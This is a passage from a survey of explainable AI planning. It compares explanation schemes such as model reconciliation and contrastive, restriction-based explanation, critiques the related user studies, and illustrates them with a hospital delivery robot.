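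Pat Langley divides the content of explanations differently. A paper called "Varieties of Explainable Agency" was on the programme of the 2019 ICAPS workshop, and Langley gave a talk with the same title at Dagstuhl in 2024. The talk distinguished structural, preference and process explanations, but the summary in the seminar report does not define them. Langley's 2019 article suggests a reading. It describes goals as the end points of chains of actions, numerical evaluations as a way to show trade-offs, and stored records of the alternatives an agent considered. On this reading, a structural explanation connects an action to the goal (the card gives access to the corridor, which leads to the ward). A preference explanation says why one option was better than another (the corridor plan costs 9 and the ramp plan 10). A process explanation reports how the system reached its decision.

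Structural and preference explanations would both usually count as model-based in the 2020 scheme, so Langley's division is finer there. Process explanations correspond roughly to algorithm-based ones. Langley's division is particularly helpful with the planner that stops at its first plan. That planner can give a structural explanation of the ramp plan and a process explanation of how it found the plan, but it can't give a preference explanation because it never compared the routes.

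The two schemes disagree about whether an explanation must report how the decision was actually made. Langley accepts only genuine reports of why a system acted as it did, not plausible rationalisations made up afterwards. Chakraborti and colleagues see an advantage in model-based explanations not depending on how the planner found the plan. A program could work out afterwards that the ramp plan needs no door card and offer this as the reason for the choice. The statement would be true and perhaps reassuring, but it would have played no part in the decision. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the plan is good, but an investigator asking why the robot keeps choosing expensive routes needs a system that recorded its alternatives when it made the choice.

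### How much the audience matters

The best test of audience among the MCTS studies is a survey by An and colleagues, in which 82 participants rated explanations of five routing decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey compared written explanations with a map and with a display of the search tree. The researchers classed the participants who knew nothing of MCTS, about 40 per cent, as non-technical and everyone else as technical. Both groups rated the written explanations highest for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability, and the advantage was larger among the non-technical participants.

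Technical knowledge therefore changed how much the text helped, but not which format was rated higher. This doesn't fit well with a table that assigns the search tree to algorithm designers and the model to everyone else, though the technical group included people with only a basic understanding of MCTS, and probably few of them were designers. The comparison also mixes content with format, since the written explanations were computed from the search tree. The ratings measure what people thought of the explanations, which may differ from what they learned.

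Differences within one audience can matter too. At Dagstuhl, Claudia Goldman described an online study in which more than 800 people experienced simulated automated driving with notifications about the car's behaviour. According to the seminar report by Baier and colleagues, understanding and trust rose significantly among participants over 60 who had used driver assistance before and didn't start out distrustful. Because this subgroup is defined by three traits, the finding needs replication before anyone designs for that group. Still, all the participants would count as end users in the 2020 table and get the same recommendation.

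## Explanations that aid reasoning and explanations that correct beliefs

Of the two kinds of model-based explanation in the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, inference reconciliation helps with reasoning and model reconciliation corrects beliefs. The survey writes $\mathbb{A}^H$ for the person's own planning ability and $\Pi^H$ for the version of the problem the person has in mind. In inference reconciliation, the person has the right problem $\Pi$ but can't get from it to the plan $\pi$ without the explanation $\mathcal{E}$:

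$$\mathbb{A}^H : \Pi \times \tau \xrightarrow{\ \mathcal{E}\ } \pi.$$

In model reconciliation, the explanation changes the problem in the person's mind:

$$\Pi^H + \mathcal{E} \to \hat{\Pi}^H \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{A} : \hat{\Pi}^H \times \tau \mapsto \pi.$$

The $\mathbb{A}$ in this formula has no superscript and denotes the planner's ability, so the formula assumes that a person with the right facts plans as well as the planner. Each definition therefore assumes that the problem the other addresses does not arise.

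### Why a step is in the plan

The oldest way to help with reasoning is to trace what a step is for. A causal link connects a step that brings about some condition with a later step that requires it. The robot's corridor plan contains this chain:

- Fetching the card gives the robot the card, which it needs to take the corridor.
- Taking the corridor brings the robot to the ward, where it has to be to unload.
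- Unloading puts the parcel at the ward, which is the goal.

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turn such a chain into a proof. Let $CR(s,p,s')$ mean that step $s$ brings about condition $p$ for step $s'$. Two of their rules are

$$CR(s,g,\text{goal}) \Rightarrow Nec(s), \qquad CR(s,p,s') \wedge Nec(s') \Rightarrow Nec(s).$$

A step is necessary if it achieves part of the goal or provides a condition for another necessary step. Unloading is necessary because it achieves part of the goal. Taking the corridor is necessary because unloading depends on it, and fetching the card is necessary because taking the corridor depends on it. The proof uses only links that are in the plan, so the explanation is correct whenever the planner is. Seegebarth and colleagues' prototype found such proofs within a few seconds, but turning them into sentences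 remained a separate task.

The proof establishes only that the rest of this plan depends on the card. The word "necessary" overstates this, since the parcel can also reach the ward by the ramp, without a card. The proof answers "Why fetch the card?" but not "Why not take the ramp?", and the same rules would justify every step of the ramp plan equally well.

### Leaving out detail

In a plan of several hundred steps, the chain from one step to the goal can be longer than anyone will read. Abstraction removes detail from the chain until the person can follow it.

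One way to do this is to group steps. Seegebarth and colleagues use the example of sending a photograph from a phone, where opening the album and selecting the picture make up "display picture". Grouping keeps the causal links that cross the group's boundary and drops those inside it. Fetching the card and taking the corridor could likewise form a group called "go to the ward". This group still brings the robot to the ward, but it no longer requires a card, because fetching the card is one of its steps. The right amount of abstraction depends on the question. "The robot goes to the ward to unload the parcel" is a complete explanation at this level, but it is useless to someone who asked about the card.

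Another way is to simplify the problem itself. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, define an abstraction as a new problem for which every solution to the original still works, such as the original with a precondition removed. They use abstractions to find out why a constraint makes a plan worse. Suppose the staff forbid the robot to fetch the card. The lowest cost rises from 9 to 10, because the robot now has to take the ramp. If the corridor door needed no card, the lowest cost would be 8 with or without the ban, so the card requirement is the cause of the difference.

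Two measures describe how good such a reason is. Let $\pi$ be the original plan and $\pi^c$ the plan under the constraint, let the subscript $\alpha$ mark the plans for the simplified problem, let $M$ be a plan's cost and let $D$ be the difference between two plans' costs. Then

$$\text{Conv} = 1 - \frac{D(\pi_\alpha, \pi^c_\alpha)}{D(\pi, \pi^c)}, \qquad \text{Pert} = \frac{D(\pi, \pi_\alpha)}{M(\pi)}.$$

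The degree of convergence is the share of the difference that the reason accounts for, here $1 - 0/1 = 1$. The degree of perturbation is how much the simplification changes the original plan's cost, here $(9-8)/9$, or about 0.11. Krarup and colleagues expected people to favour reasons with a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0.

The researchers asked 20 participants two questions about each of four problems, such as why a delivery takes longer with one truck than with another, and report that people use abstractions to explain such differences. This finding depends a good deal on how the researchers coded the answers. They took the reason a participant gave, removed the matching detail from a formal version of the problem, and checked whether the difference shrank. Almost any reason that comes from the problem description can count as an abstraction under this procedure, so the study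 is probably better evidence of which reasons people pick than of whether they arrive at them by simplifying the problem.

### Correcting the fewest beliefs

Explanations that aid reasoning don't help a nurse who wrongly thinks the lift is running. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticised planners that explain themselves only in terms of their own model, calling this a "soliloquy". They proposed that the planner should instead look for differences between its model and the person's, and correct the ones that matter.

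Let $\mathcal{M}^R$ be the robot's model and $\mathcal{M}^H$ the person's. Let $C(\pi,\mathcal{M})$ be the cost of a plan in a model (infinite if the plan doesn't reach the goal there), and $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in its own model. A function $\Gamma$ writes a model as a set of simple facts, such as "taking the corridor requires the card". An explanation changes some of the person's facts to match the robot's, which produces a corrected model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$. The best explanation is the smallest change that makes the robot's plan optimal for the person too:

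$$\min_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}} \left|\Gamma(\widehat{\mathcal{M}})\,\Delta\,\Gamma(\mathcal{M}^H)\right| \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi^*,\widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}.$$

The symbol $\Delta$ picks out the facts that are in one set but not in the other.

Suppose the nurse believes that the lift works, that the corridor door needs no card, and that taking the ramp costs 9, when it actually costs 8. The robot's plan of fetching the card and taking the corridor costs 9.

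| Beliefs corrected | Best plan in the nurse's model | Cost | Is the robot's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lift | 5 | No |
| Lift | Corridor without card | 8 | No |
| Door | Lift | 5 | No |
| Ramp | Lift | 5 | No |
| Lift and door | Corridor with card | 9 | Yes |
| Lift and ramp | Corridor without card | 8 | No |
| Door and ramp | Lift | 5 | No |
| All three | Corridor with card | 9 | Yes |

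The smallest explanation is "The lift is out of service, and the corridor door needs a card." If the robot mentions only the lift, the nurse will wonder why it wastes a unit of charge on the card, and if it mentions only the door, the nurse will wonder why it doesn't take the lift. The explanation can leave out the ramp, because the ramp plan uses 11 units of charge in the nurse's model and 10 in reality, and both are more than 9. The nurse still has a false belief about the ramp, but this is harmless until the ramp becomes a serious option.

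Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's model. Their basic definition of an explanation requires only that it bring the plan's cost closer to the lowest possible cost in that model. Correcting the lift alone therefore counts as an explanation, because it cuts the gap from 4 to 1. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) also uses the looser definition.

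A complete explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. The 2017 paper illustrates this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. One action, "tuck", does both. Someone who knows of neither requirement will think the action pointless, and learning that the arm must be tucked in is enough to justify it. But if they later learn that the torso must also be low, without learning that "tuck" lowers it, they will expect a separate crouching step and the plan will look wrong again. An explanation that no further correction can undo is called monotonic, and it may have to be longer.

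### Searching through models

The program finds the smallest complete explanation by searching through possible models instead of possible plans. It starts with the person's model and checks whether the robot's plan is optimal there. If not, it tries every model with one correction, then every model with two, and so on, so the first model in which the plan is optimal also has the fewest corrections. To save time, it first tries corrections that affect the robot's plan or the best rival plan in the current model. In the nurse example, it would leave the correction about the ramp for later, because neither the robot's plan nor the lift plan uses the ramp. The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model instead and puts back as many of the person's mistakes as it can while keeping the plan optimal.

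With $n$ differences there are $2^n$ models, and checking each means solving a planning problem. In a block-stacking domain, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The explanations were often short. Four block-stacking problems with ten differences needed only two or three corrections each, though some parcel-delivery problems needed corrections for all five of their differences. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a faster version that replaces the check for optimality with simpler tests. On each of two delivery problems, it returned three corrections where the smallest complete explanation had five, so those explanations must have been incomplete.

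### The same problem in logic

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, restate the task so that it applies beyond planning. The robot has a knowledge base $KB_a$, a set of logical statements from which some conclusion $\varphi$ follows. The conclusion doesn't follow from the person's knowledge base $KB_h$. The task is to find a set of statements $\epsilon$ such that

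$$KB_h \wedge \epsilon \models \varphi,$$

with as few statements as possible that are new to the person.

Their method starts by supposing that the conclusion is false. For the conclusion "No plan costs less than 9", it supposes that some plan does cost less than 9, which contradicts the robot's statements. This example ignores the ramp for now. Removing "The lift is out of service" would resolve the contradiction, because the lift plan could then cost 5. Removing "The door needs a card" would also resolve it, because the corridor would then cost 8. Each of these statements is by itself a minimal correction, a smallest set of statements whose removal makes the rest consistent. An explanation has to include at least one statement from every minimal correction, which here means both. The program finds minimal corrections one at a time, chooses the smallest set that includes a statement from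 each one found so far, and stops when that set is enough to prove the conclusion.

The 2020 algorithm first deletes any of the person's beliefs that contradict the robot's knowledge base. If the costs were written as statements, it would delete the nurse's belief that taking the ramp costs 9, then have to supply the true figure before it could rule out a lower-cost route. This would bring back the unnecessary third correction. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, repair only the beliefs that contradict the explanation itself, so the nurse's belief about the ramp is left unchanged. They also extend the method to hybrid problems, in which actions take time and quantities such as fuel change continuously. Their program was faster than the 2017 search when explanations were long or the knowledge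 base was small, but not in every case.

The logical version shows how the two kinds of explanation are related. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) computes both with nearly the same procedure. A "monolithic" explanation is the smallest set of statements that proves the conclusion from one knowledge base, whoever is listening. A model reconciling explanation also takes the listener's knowledge base into account.

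### What people did with the explanations

The best-known experiments are two simulated search-and-rescue studies by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), published under the same main title as the 2017 paper. In one of them, 22 people played the robot. Each had to justify 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on that map. The 12 people who only had to be convincing mostly marked every difference. The 10 who also had to use as little information as possible mostly produced the smallest complete explanation. People can evidently work out minimal explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them unless someone asks for brevity. (The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so marking everything was easy.)

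The participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Although they were instructed only to correct a map, many added notes that helped with reasoning, and some compared the cost of the route with the cost of particular alternatives.

In the other study, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, but there was no comparison group without explanations. Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already optimal on their own map, where model reconciliation has nothing to explain. The scoring encouraged them to ask. A correct judgement earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and an explanation deducted 5, so anyone less than about 93 per cent sure would gain by asking if the explanation would settle the matter. But a perfect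 planner would have been sure, so the result counts against the assumption that people with the right facts need no further help.

Later studies taught participants a false model first, so that researchers didn't have to guess what they believed. In the 2022 experiment by Vasileiou and colleagues, participants made a plan from faulty information and then tried to correct the plan. Of those who saw an explanation before correcting it, 91 per cent succeeded, against 24 per cent of a control group that saw none. The effect is large, but the control group lacked a fact it needed. The comparison therefore shows that the explanations conveyed the fact, but not whether giving the smallest possible correction works better than conveying it another way.

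In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022) used a similar design to compare visual explanations with text. They recruited 200 people and analysed results from 170, each of whom had been taught one of two false beliefs: that planes could fly between any two places, when only some places had airfields, or that a package started in the wrong place. The visual version drew the state of the world, showed which conditions each action needed and highlighted the errors. People who used it answered an average of 5.4 out of 7 comprehension questions correctly, against 4.8 for those who read text, a statistically significant difference. They also corrected their plans more often (70.1 per cent against 62.7 per cent), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.303).

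Both experiments dropped participants who couldn't make a valid plan from the faulty information. Without this filter, the researchers couldn't have known what the participants believed. The filter also left a sample of fairly good planners, for whom correcting a belief is most likely to be enough.

### When a person has both problems

Suppose a nurse believes that the lift works and judges routes by counting their steps. If told that the lift is out of service, the nurse will expect the ramp plan, which has three steps, and object to the corridor plan, which has four. The explanation is complete by the formal definition, because the corridor plan is now optimal in the nurse's model. But the nurse hasn't worked that out, and still needs to be told that the corridor plan has a cost of 9 and the ramp plan a cost of 10. The cost comparison alone would also fail, because it doesn't mention the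 lift.

This may have happened in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. Eleven people answered at least six of the seven comprehension questions correctly but still failed to correct their plans. The researchers attributed this to typing errors. It is equally possible that these people had the right beliefs but couldn't turn them into a plan, and nothing in the study shows which explanation is right.

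It is easy to combine the survey's two formulas by putting the person's own ability $\mathbb{A}^H$ into the definition of model reconciliation. The corrected beliefs then have to be enough for this person rather than for an ideal planner, so the smallest explanation can grow or shrink. The nurse who counts steps needs more than the missing facts, while someone who would never have thought of the lift doesn't need to hear about it. Researchers have already moved in this direction with systems that correct and simplify a person's model at the same time. The survey's summary table lists three works under both headings.

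The wording of an explanation doesn't determine its category either. "The robot fetched the card because the corridor door needs one" gives a causal link to a nurse who knew about the door and corrects the beliefs of one who didn't. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a system that summarises a plan by running model reconciliation on an imaginary listener who knows nothing. The "corrections" it produces are the causal links that justify each step. Help with reasoning and correction of beliefs therefore work better as two separate scales than as two branches of a tree. An explanation can score on either or both, and rating it requires knowing something about the listener.

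### When nobody knows what the person believes

That requirement is also the main objection to model reconciliation. A hospital robot isn't given a list of each nurse's mistaken beliefs. Kumar and colleagues call obtaining the person's model an open problem, and the 2017 paper assumed that the model was available, in the same formal language as the robot's. This model is also easy to confuse with the person's beliefs about the world. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines it as the person's estimate of the robot's model, which can differ from those beliefs. A technician may know that the lift is broken and be surprised by the robot's plan only because they thought the robot didn't know.

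The survey replies that the robot draws the content of the explanation from its own model and uses its estimate of the person's beliefs only to choose which parts are worth mentioning. On this view, a bad estimate can't make the explanation false, but it can make it fail. If the robot wrongly assumes that the nurse knows about the lift, it will mention only the door, and the nurse will still be waiting for the robot to take the lift.

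Several methods try to manage with less knowledge. One works with a set of possible models instead of one, which also suits a robot explaining itself to several people at once. Another estimates the person's beliefs from the alternative they ask about. For example, a nurse who asks "Why not the lift?" probably believes the lift would work. A third learns from people's reactions which facts make which steps understandable, without building a model of the person. Such systems can give false explanations that satisfy people, whereas the 2017 method allows only changes that agree with the robot's model.

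Agreement with the robot's model guarantees that a belief is true only if the model is correct, and Vasileiou and colleagues list the model's correctness among the assumptions of their approach. If an engineer repaired the lift this morning and nobody updated the table, the nurse who believes that the lift works is right, but the robot will try to convince them that it doesn't. The 2017 paper allows for a person who argues back and gets the robot's model changed, but its algorithm only changes the person's model to bring it closer to the robot's.

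*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) accepts that the person and the planner may have different models, but doesn't try to reconstruct the person's. Instead, it turns the person's question into an extra constraint on the planner's problem, which the planner then solves again. A nurse who asks why the robot doesn't take the ramp gets a ramp plan costing 10 to compare with the corridor plan's 9, and the robot doesn't need to know why the nurse asked. The method relies on people to ask about the right thing, but a nurse who doesn't know that a belief is false may never question it.

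## Classification by question, and contrastive explanation

A planner usually can't observe what a nurse believes, but it has the nurse's question. Several researchers have therefore classified explanations by the questions they answer. Fox and colleagues proposed six such questions in 2017.

| Question | What it concerns | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you do that?" | The plan | Why fetch the card? |
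| Why didn't you do something else? | The plan | Why not take the ramp? |
| Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than something else? | The plan | Why does the corridor plan use less charge than the ramp plan? |
| "Why can't you do that?" | The absence of a plan | Why can't the robot do both errands? |
| "Why do I need to replan at this point?" | Execution | Why does the robot need a new plan now that the ramp is wet? |
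| "Why do I not need to replan at this point?" | Execution | Why does the plan still work although the robot is running late? |

The list covers more than the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, which left out execution. Fox and colleagues illustrate an execution question with an underwater robot on an inspection mission. Software tracked every fact that the rest of the plan relied on. At time 215 the robot observed that two points on its route weren't connected, and the plan needed that connection at time 401. The software could therefore report why the robot had to replan, long before the plan would have failed.

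The six questions overlap, as Fox and colleagues partly acknowledge. They describe the question about efficiency as a refinement of "Why didn't you do something else?" They also suspect that someone who asks "Why did you do that?" about a short plan usually means "I would have done something else." With a long plan, the person may be asking because they can't see which later step the action supports.

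### Fact and foil

Someone who asks "Why did the robot take the corridor rather than the ramp?" is contrasting what happened (the fact) with an alternative (the foil). For Chakraborti and colleagues, the foil is a rival plan, but in the wider literature it can be any event that didn't happen. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative.

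In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) gives two reasons why this matters. People tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, so the foil reveals what they expected and what they may not know. A contrastive answer is also easier to give and follow, because it can leave out whatever the two cases share. If a program labels a photograph "crow" and someone asks why not "magpie", the answer should mention the magpie's white colouring and leave out the beak and feathers, which both birds have. In the robot example, loading and unloading take the same number of units in both plans, so the answer only has to compare the card and the corridor, at 7 units, with the ramp, at 8.

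Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is a hypothetical alternative called a foil, from "Why P here but Q there?", where Q actually happened and is called a surrogate. A nurse might ask why the robot took the corridor rather than the ramp, which the planner can answer by examining other plans for today's problem. If the nurse asks why the robot took the corridor today but the lift last week, the planner needs a record of last week's problem, which would show that the lift was running then.

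Not all philosophers accept that why-questions are contrastive. Miller reports Temple's objection that "Why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "Why P and not Q?" Peter Lipton replied that a full answer to the ordinary question would have to explain both P and the absence of Q, which is more than the person asking wants to know. Van Bouwel and Weber accept three kinds of contrastive question but add a non-contrastive kind about plain facts.

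### What people ask about plans

Benjamin Krarup and five colleagues tested the idea on plans in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. They recruited 15 people with no background in planning, who read detailed descriptions of three problems and watched an animation of a plan for each: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down their questions and rewatched each video until they had no more. They could ask anything about the river video, but for the other two the researchers told them to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan.

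The participants took 44 minutes on average and asked 168 questions in total, about 11 each. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" questions and 5 were "how" questions. The researchers classed 151 as contrastive questions about the plan, which is 90 per cent of the total, and sorted them into seven types. (The hospital examples involving time assume that the robot's actions have durations.)

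| Type of question | Number | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Why use this action, rather than not use it? | 75 | Why fetch the card? |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | 35 | Why take the corridor rather than the ramp? |
| Why not use this action? | 17 | Why not take the ramp? |
| Why these actions in this order, rather than the reverse? | 10 | Why fetch the card before loading the parcel? |
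| Why use this action outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 | Why unload at night, and not only during the day? |
| Why at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 | Why leave at noon, and not at least an hour earlier? |
| Why not use this action within a certain period? | 2 | Why not run the errand between two and three? |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 | What is the card for? |

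The last row contains all the "what" and "how" questions, plus six "why" questions that weren't about the plan, such as why a pink square in the animation turned green.

The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on how the researchers coded the questions. If a participant asked why an action was in the plan and mentioned no alternative, they treated leaving the action out as the foil. Under this rule, any "why" question about an action counts as contrastive, whatever the participant had in mind. Only one question type requires the participant to name a different action they expected, and it contains 35 questions, 21 per cent of the total.

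The finding that people mostly ask "why" questions is more secure, at least in this setting. The instruction to ask only about decisions could have inflated their share, but the share was highest for the river video, which was shown without that instruction (65 out of 67). However, the participants already knew how each problem worked. Krarup and colleagues mention an automated drilling project in which users at first asked mainly about the model in general, then about particular decisions once they trusted it. They also cite a study of people assessing a program that played the computer game StarCraft, where more than 70 per cent of the questions were "what" questions, largely because the players wanted information the game had hidden from them.

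The seven types leave out much of what Fox and colleagues listed. None covers questions about replanning or comparisons of whole plans by safety or cost. Miller's "here but there" questions have no type either, because every foil is a change to the one plan the participants had just watched. "Why not do both errands?" fits the type for unused actions, but so do the ramp and lift questions. The scheme therefore groups together a foil that works but costs more, a foil that fails because of a fact the nurse doesn't know, and a foil that would use too much charge.

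### Turning a question into a constraint

Each type of question corresponds to a different constraint on the planning problem. If $\Pi$ is the original problem and $\phi$ is the constraint, the restricted problem is

$$\Pi' = \Pi \times \phi,$$

where every plan for $\Pi'$ is a plan for $\Pi$ that also satisfies $\phi$. (The symbol $\times$ here means adding a constraint.) Once the planner has solved the restricted problem, a separate program checks the result against the original model, and the person sees both plans with the differences highlighted. They can then ask about the new plan, or add another constraint.

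For "Why not take the ramp?", the constraint is that the robot must take the ramp. The program adds a new effect to the action "take ramp", a fact that records that the robot has taken it, and makes this fact part of the goal. The planner needs no modification, because to the planner this is just another problem with one more goal. The comparison looks like this:

| Step | Original plan | Plan with the ramp |
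|---|---|---|
| Fetch door card | 1 | – |
| Load parcel | 1 | 1 |
| Take corridor | 6 | – |
| Take ramp | – | 8 |
| Unload parcel | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |

To forbid an action, the program adds a fact that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires it to be true at the end. For "Why fetch the card?", this also produces the ramp plan, so two questions of different types can get the same answer. To replace one action with another at a given point, the program carries out the plan up to that point, applies the suggested action and plans again from there.

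*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* distinguishes four possible results. The alternative may be worse, as the ramp plan is. It may be better, and the researchers think the system should then say so and show why. Each plan may be better in a different respect. For instance, if the staff also want as few steps as possible, the ramp plan is better in that respect because it has three steps and the corridor plan has four. Or there may be no plan that satisfies the constraint.

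The 2020 survey's definition of a successful explanation can't handle cases where the alternative is better than the original plan. With the restriction method, a nurse who asks why the robot took the ramp and not the corridor gets the corridor plan and can use it. Tests with randomly generated questions also found better alternatives. In one problem, where trucks and hoists had to move and stack crates, replacing a single action cut the plan's duration by about a third.

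When no plan satisfies the constraint, the method is much less helpful. The nurse learns that the planner found no plan that uses the lift, but not that the lift is out of service. Failing to find a plan also doesn't prove that none exists. In the tests, the planner failed to answer 86 of 840 random questions within its time limit, although the researchers had already replaced any question that they could prove had no answer. It failed most often on questions that forbade an action (30 of 120), which was the type that people had asked most. Speed was otherwise a minor problem, since the median delay compared with solving the original problem was under four seconds for every problem reported.

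### Does the comparison explain anything?

The preprint of *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* also reports a test of the system on 20 volunteers, who had to understand a plan for two warehouse robots. All of them could ask questions and see the resulting plan next to the original, but only half saw the differences marked in colour and the costs highlighted. Those with highlighting asked more questions (5.1 on average, against 3.7) and were more satisfied (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3).

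Both groups received a contrastive answer, so the experiment measured the benefit of highlighting and can't show whether contrastive explanations work better than other kinds. It also measured satisfaction rather than understanding. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for the reported test statistic ($t = 5.57$) in a comparison of 20 people. The analysis probably treated each person's answers to the questionnaire items as independent.

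Some participants wanted the logic behind a decision, or an argument for one option over the others, and comparing two plans provides neither. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a plan for two planetary rovers had Rover0 take a rock sample, and the question was why Rover1 didn't do it. With Rover0's sampling action ruled out, the planner produced a plan that took 63 time units instead of 53 and gave all the work to Rover1. The next question was why Rover1 did everything. The planner then had to include Rover0, so it added a drive that achieved nothing. The actual reason was that the rock sample was the only task Rover0 could do, because it couldn't reach one of the sites and lacked the right camera. This reason wasn't in any of the alternative plans, and Fox and colleagues had to work it out from the problem description.

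Rover0's useless drive shows that, in general, a planner can satisfy a constraint without properly testing the suggestion behind it. Suppose the robot is following the ramp plan and a nurse asks why it doesn't fetch the card. If the table also had an action for returning the card, the planner could fetch the card, return it and continue as before. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner to return to the state in which the person made the suggestion. But it can still rejoin the original plan a few steps later, and then the explanation can only compare the costs of the two stretches where the plans differ.

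Even without a way to return the card, a planner that doesn't minimize cost could fetch the card, load the parcel, take the ramp anyway and unload. This plan has a cost of 11 and makes the card look like a waste of charge, even though the card allows the lower-cost corridor plan.

Krarup and colleagues tried requiring the suggested action to contribute to the goal. In their warehouse example, someone might ask why a robot called Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, which nobody needs. With the simple constraint, Tom sets up the shelf and then carries on with the original plan, so the total time rises from 20 to 23 units. With the stricter constraint, Tom sets up the shelf, later puts a pallet on it, and immediately picks the pallet up again. Setting up the shelf is now necessary for putting the pallet there, since a robot can't unload onto a shelf that isn't ready, but the plan takes 29 time units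 and would still work if all three actions were removed. Ruling out such groups of redundant actions would probably take a long search. Krarup and colleagues point out that it might not always be desirable either, because people sometimes want to know whether a plan has room for an extra action that serves no stated goal.

### Explaining through the properties of plans

Rebecca Eifler and colleagues (2020) answer contrastive questions differently. As *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes their approach, they don't present one plan that contains the foil, but explain which other properties would hold if the foil did. A property is anything that is true or false of a plan, such as "delivers the parcel" or "leaves at least 3 units of charge". The useful relationships are those that hold for every plan:

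$$\text{for every plan } \pi \text{ of } \Pi:\quad p(\pi) \Rightarrow q(\pi).$$

If $p$ is the foil and $q$ is something the person would rather avoid, then $q$ is the reason for not choosing $p$. In the hospital, every plan that delivers the parcel by the ramp leaves the robot with at most 2 units of charge, whereas the corridor plan leaves 3. A nurse who wants the robot to keep 3 units in reserve therefore has a reason not to choose the ramp. The reason covers every ramp plan, so it doesn't depend on which one the planner found, and a plan with a useless detour can't mislead anyone.

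This approach also gives a better answer to the question about both errands. If the delivery is treated as a property that a plan may lack, the answer is that every plan that includes the laboratory errand leaves the parcel undelivered. The restriction method would return no plan at all. (Two goals that the robot can achieve separately but not together form what researchers call a minimal conflict, which can also explain why a problem has no solution.)

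The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which properties matter. If nobody lists the reserve of charge, the explanation can't include it. The restriction method needs no such list, and it gives people a complete plan to inspect for consequences nobody thought of. Both answers are contrastive and respond to the same question, so neither the label "contrastive" nor the type of question distinguishes them.

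### Extensions

Sarwar's thesis applies the restriction method to hybrid systems, in which some quantities change continuously. Its list of eight question types differs from the one that came out of the user study, so even researchers who use the same method don't use the same types. The list includes questions about why an action occurs as often as it does and whether the plan could take less time or fewer steps. It has no separate type for adding an unused action, the third most common type among the study's 15 participants.

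Two of Sarwar's additions address weaknesses described above. The program repeatedly changes the restricted problem and solves it again to find the best alternative it can, so people are less likely to judge a good suggestion by a poor plan. It can also try to prove that no plan exists within set limits, which is useful because no algorithm can settle every planning problem for hybrid systems, and a failed search may be only weak evidence that no plan exists. The evaluation compares the quality of the alternative plans with the originals and measures how quickly a web-based tool responds with two different planners. It does not test whether the answers help the people who ask.

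Other extensions change what people can contrast. Krarup and colleagues added a component that checks whether each plan is permissible under a chosen moral principle, so people can compare plans by their ethics as well as their cost. Miller mentions Michael Winikoff's debugging system for agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions. Its users can ask why an agent doesn't believe something. The foil is then a belief, which fits none of the seven types because they are all about actions.

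### When nobody states the foil

People often leave the foil out. A working group at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar, in the report by Baier and colleagues, gives the example "Why did you open the door?" and notes that many algorithms can't start without an alternative to compare. The group considered four ways to supply one:

- Assume that the foil is a small change to the fact, such as leaving the door closed or opening the window. This is appealing, but a program may struggle to identify the natural alternatives.
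- Offer a list of common foils, taken from user studies or from experts, and let the person confirm one. This suits a well-defined task such as driving better than a household robot that may do almost anything.
- Group similar actions together and choose a foil from the same group, so that for a lane change to the right, the foil is a lane change to the left. The groups are hard to form, because the actions in a planning problem differ in their level of detail.
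- Learn from earlier requests which foils people usually mean. The amount of data required grows with the complexity of the problem.

The choice of foil can determine the answer. Suppose a nurse asks "Why fetch the card?" without naming an alternative. If the foil is not fetching it, the answer is that the robot would have to take the ramp, at a cost of 10 instead of 9. If the foil is loading the parcel first, the answer is that the order makes no difference, because both versions cost 9. If the nurse has no alternative in mind and only wants to know what the card is for, the causal link is enough: the robot needs the card to take the corridor.

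The system in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* avoids the problem by having people choose a type of question from a menu and fill in the actions. This is close to the working group's idea of a list with confirmation, and it means the person always supplies the foil. But people have to phrase their questions in the planner's vocabulary. Someone who wants to know why a pallet took so long to arrive can't ask that directly, because the system has no constraint for the time between two actions. They have to ask a series of questions about when each action happened.

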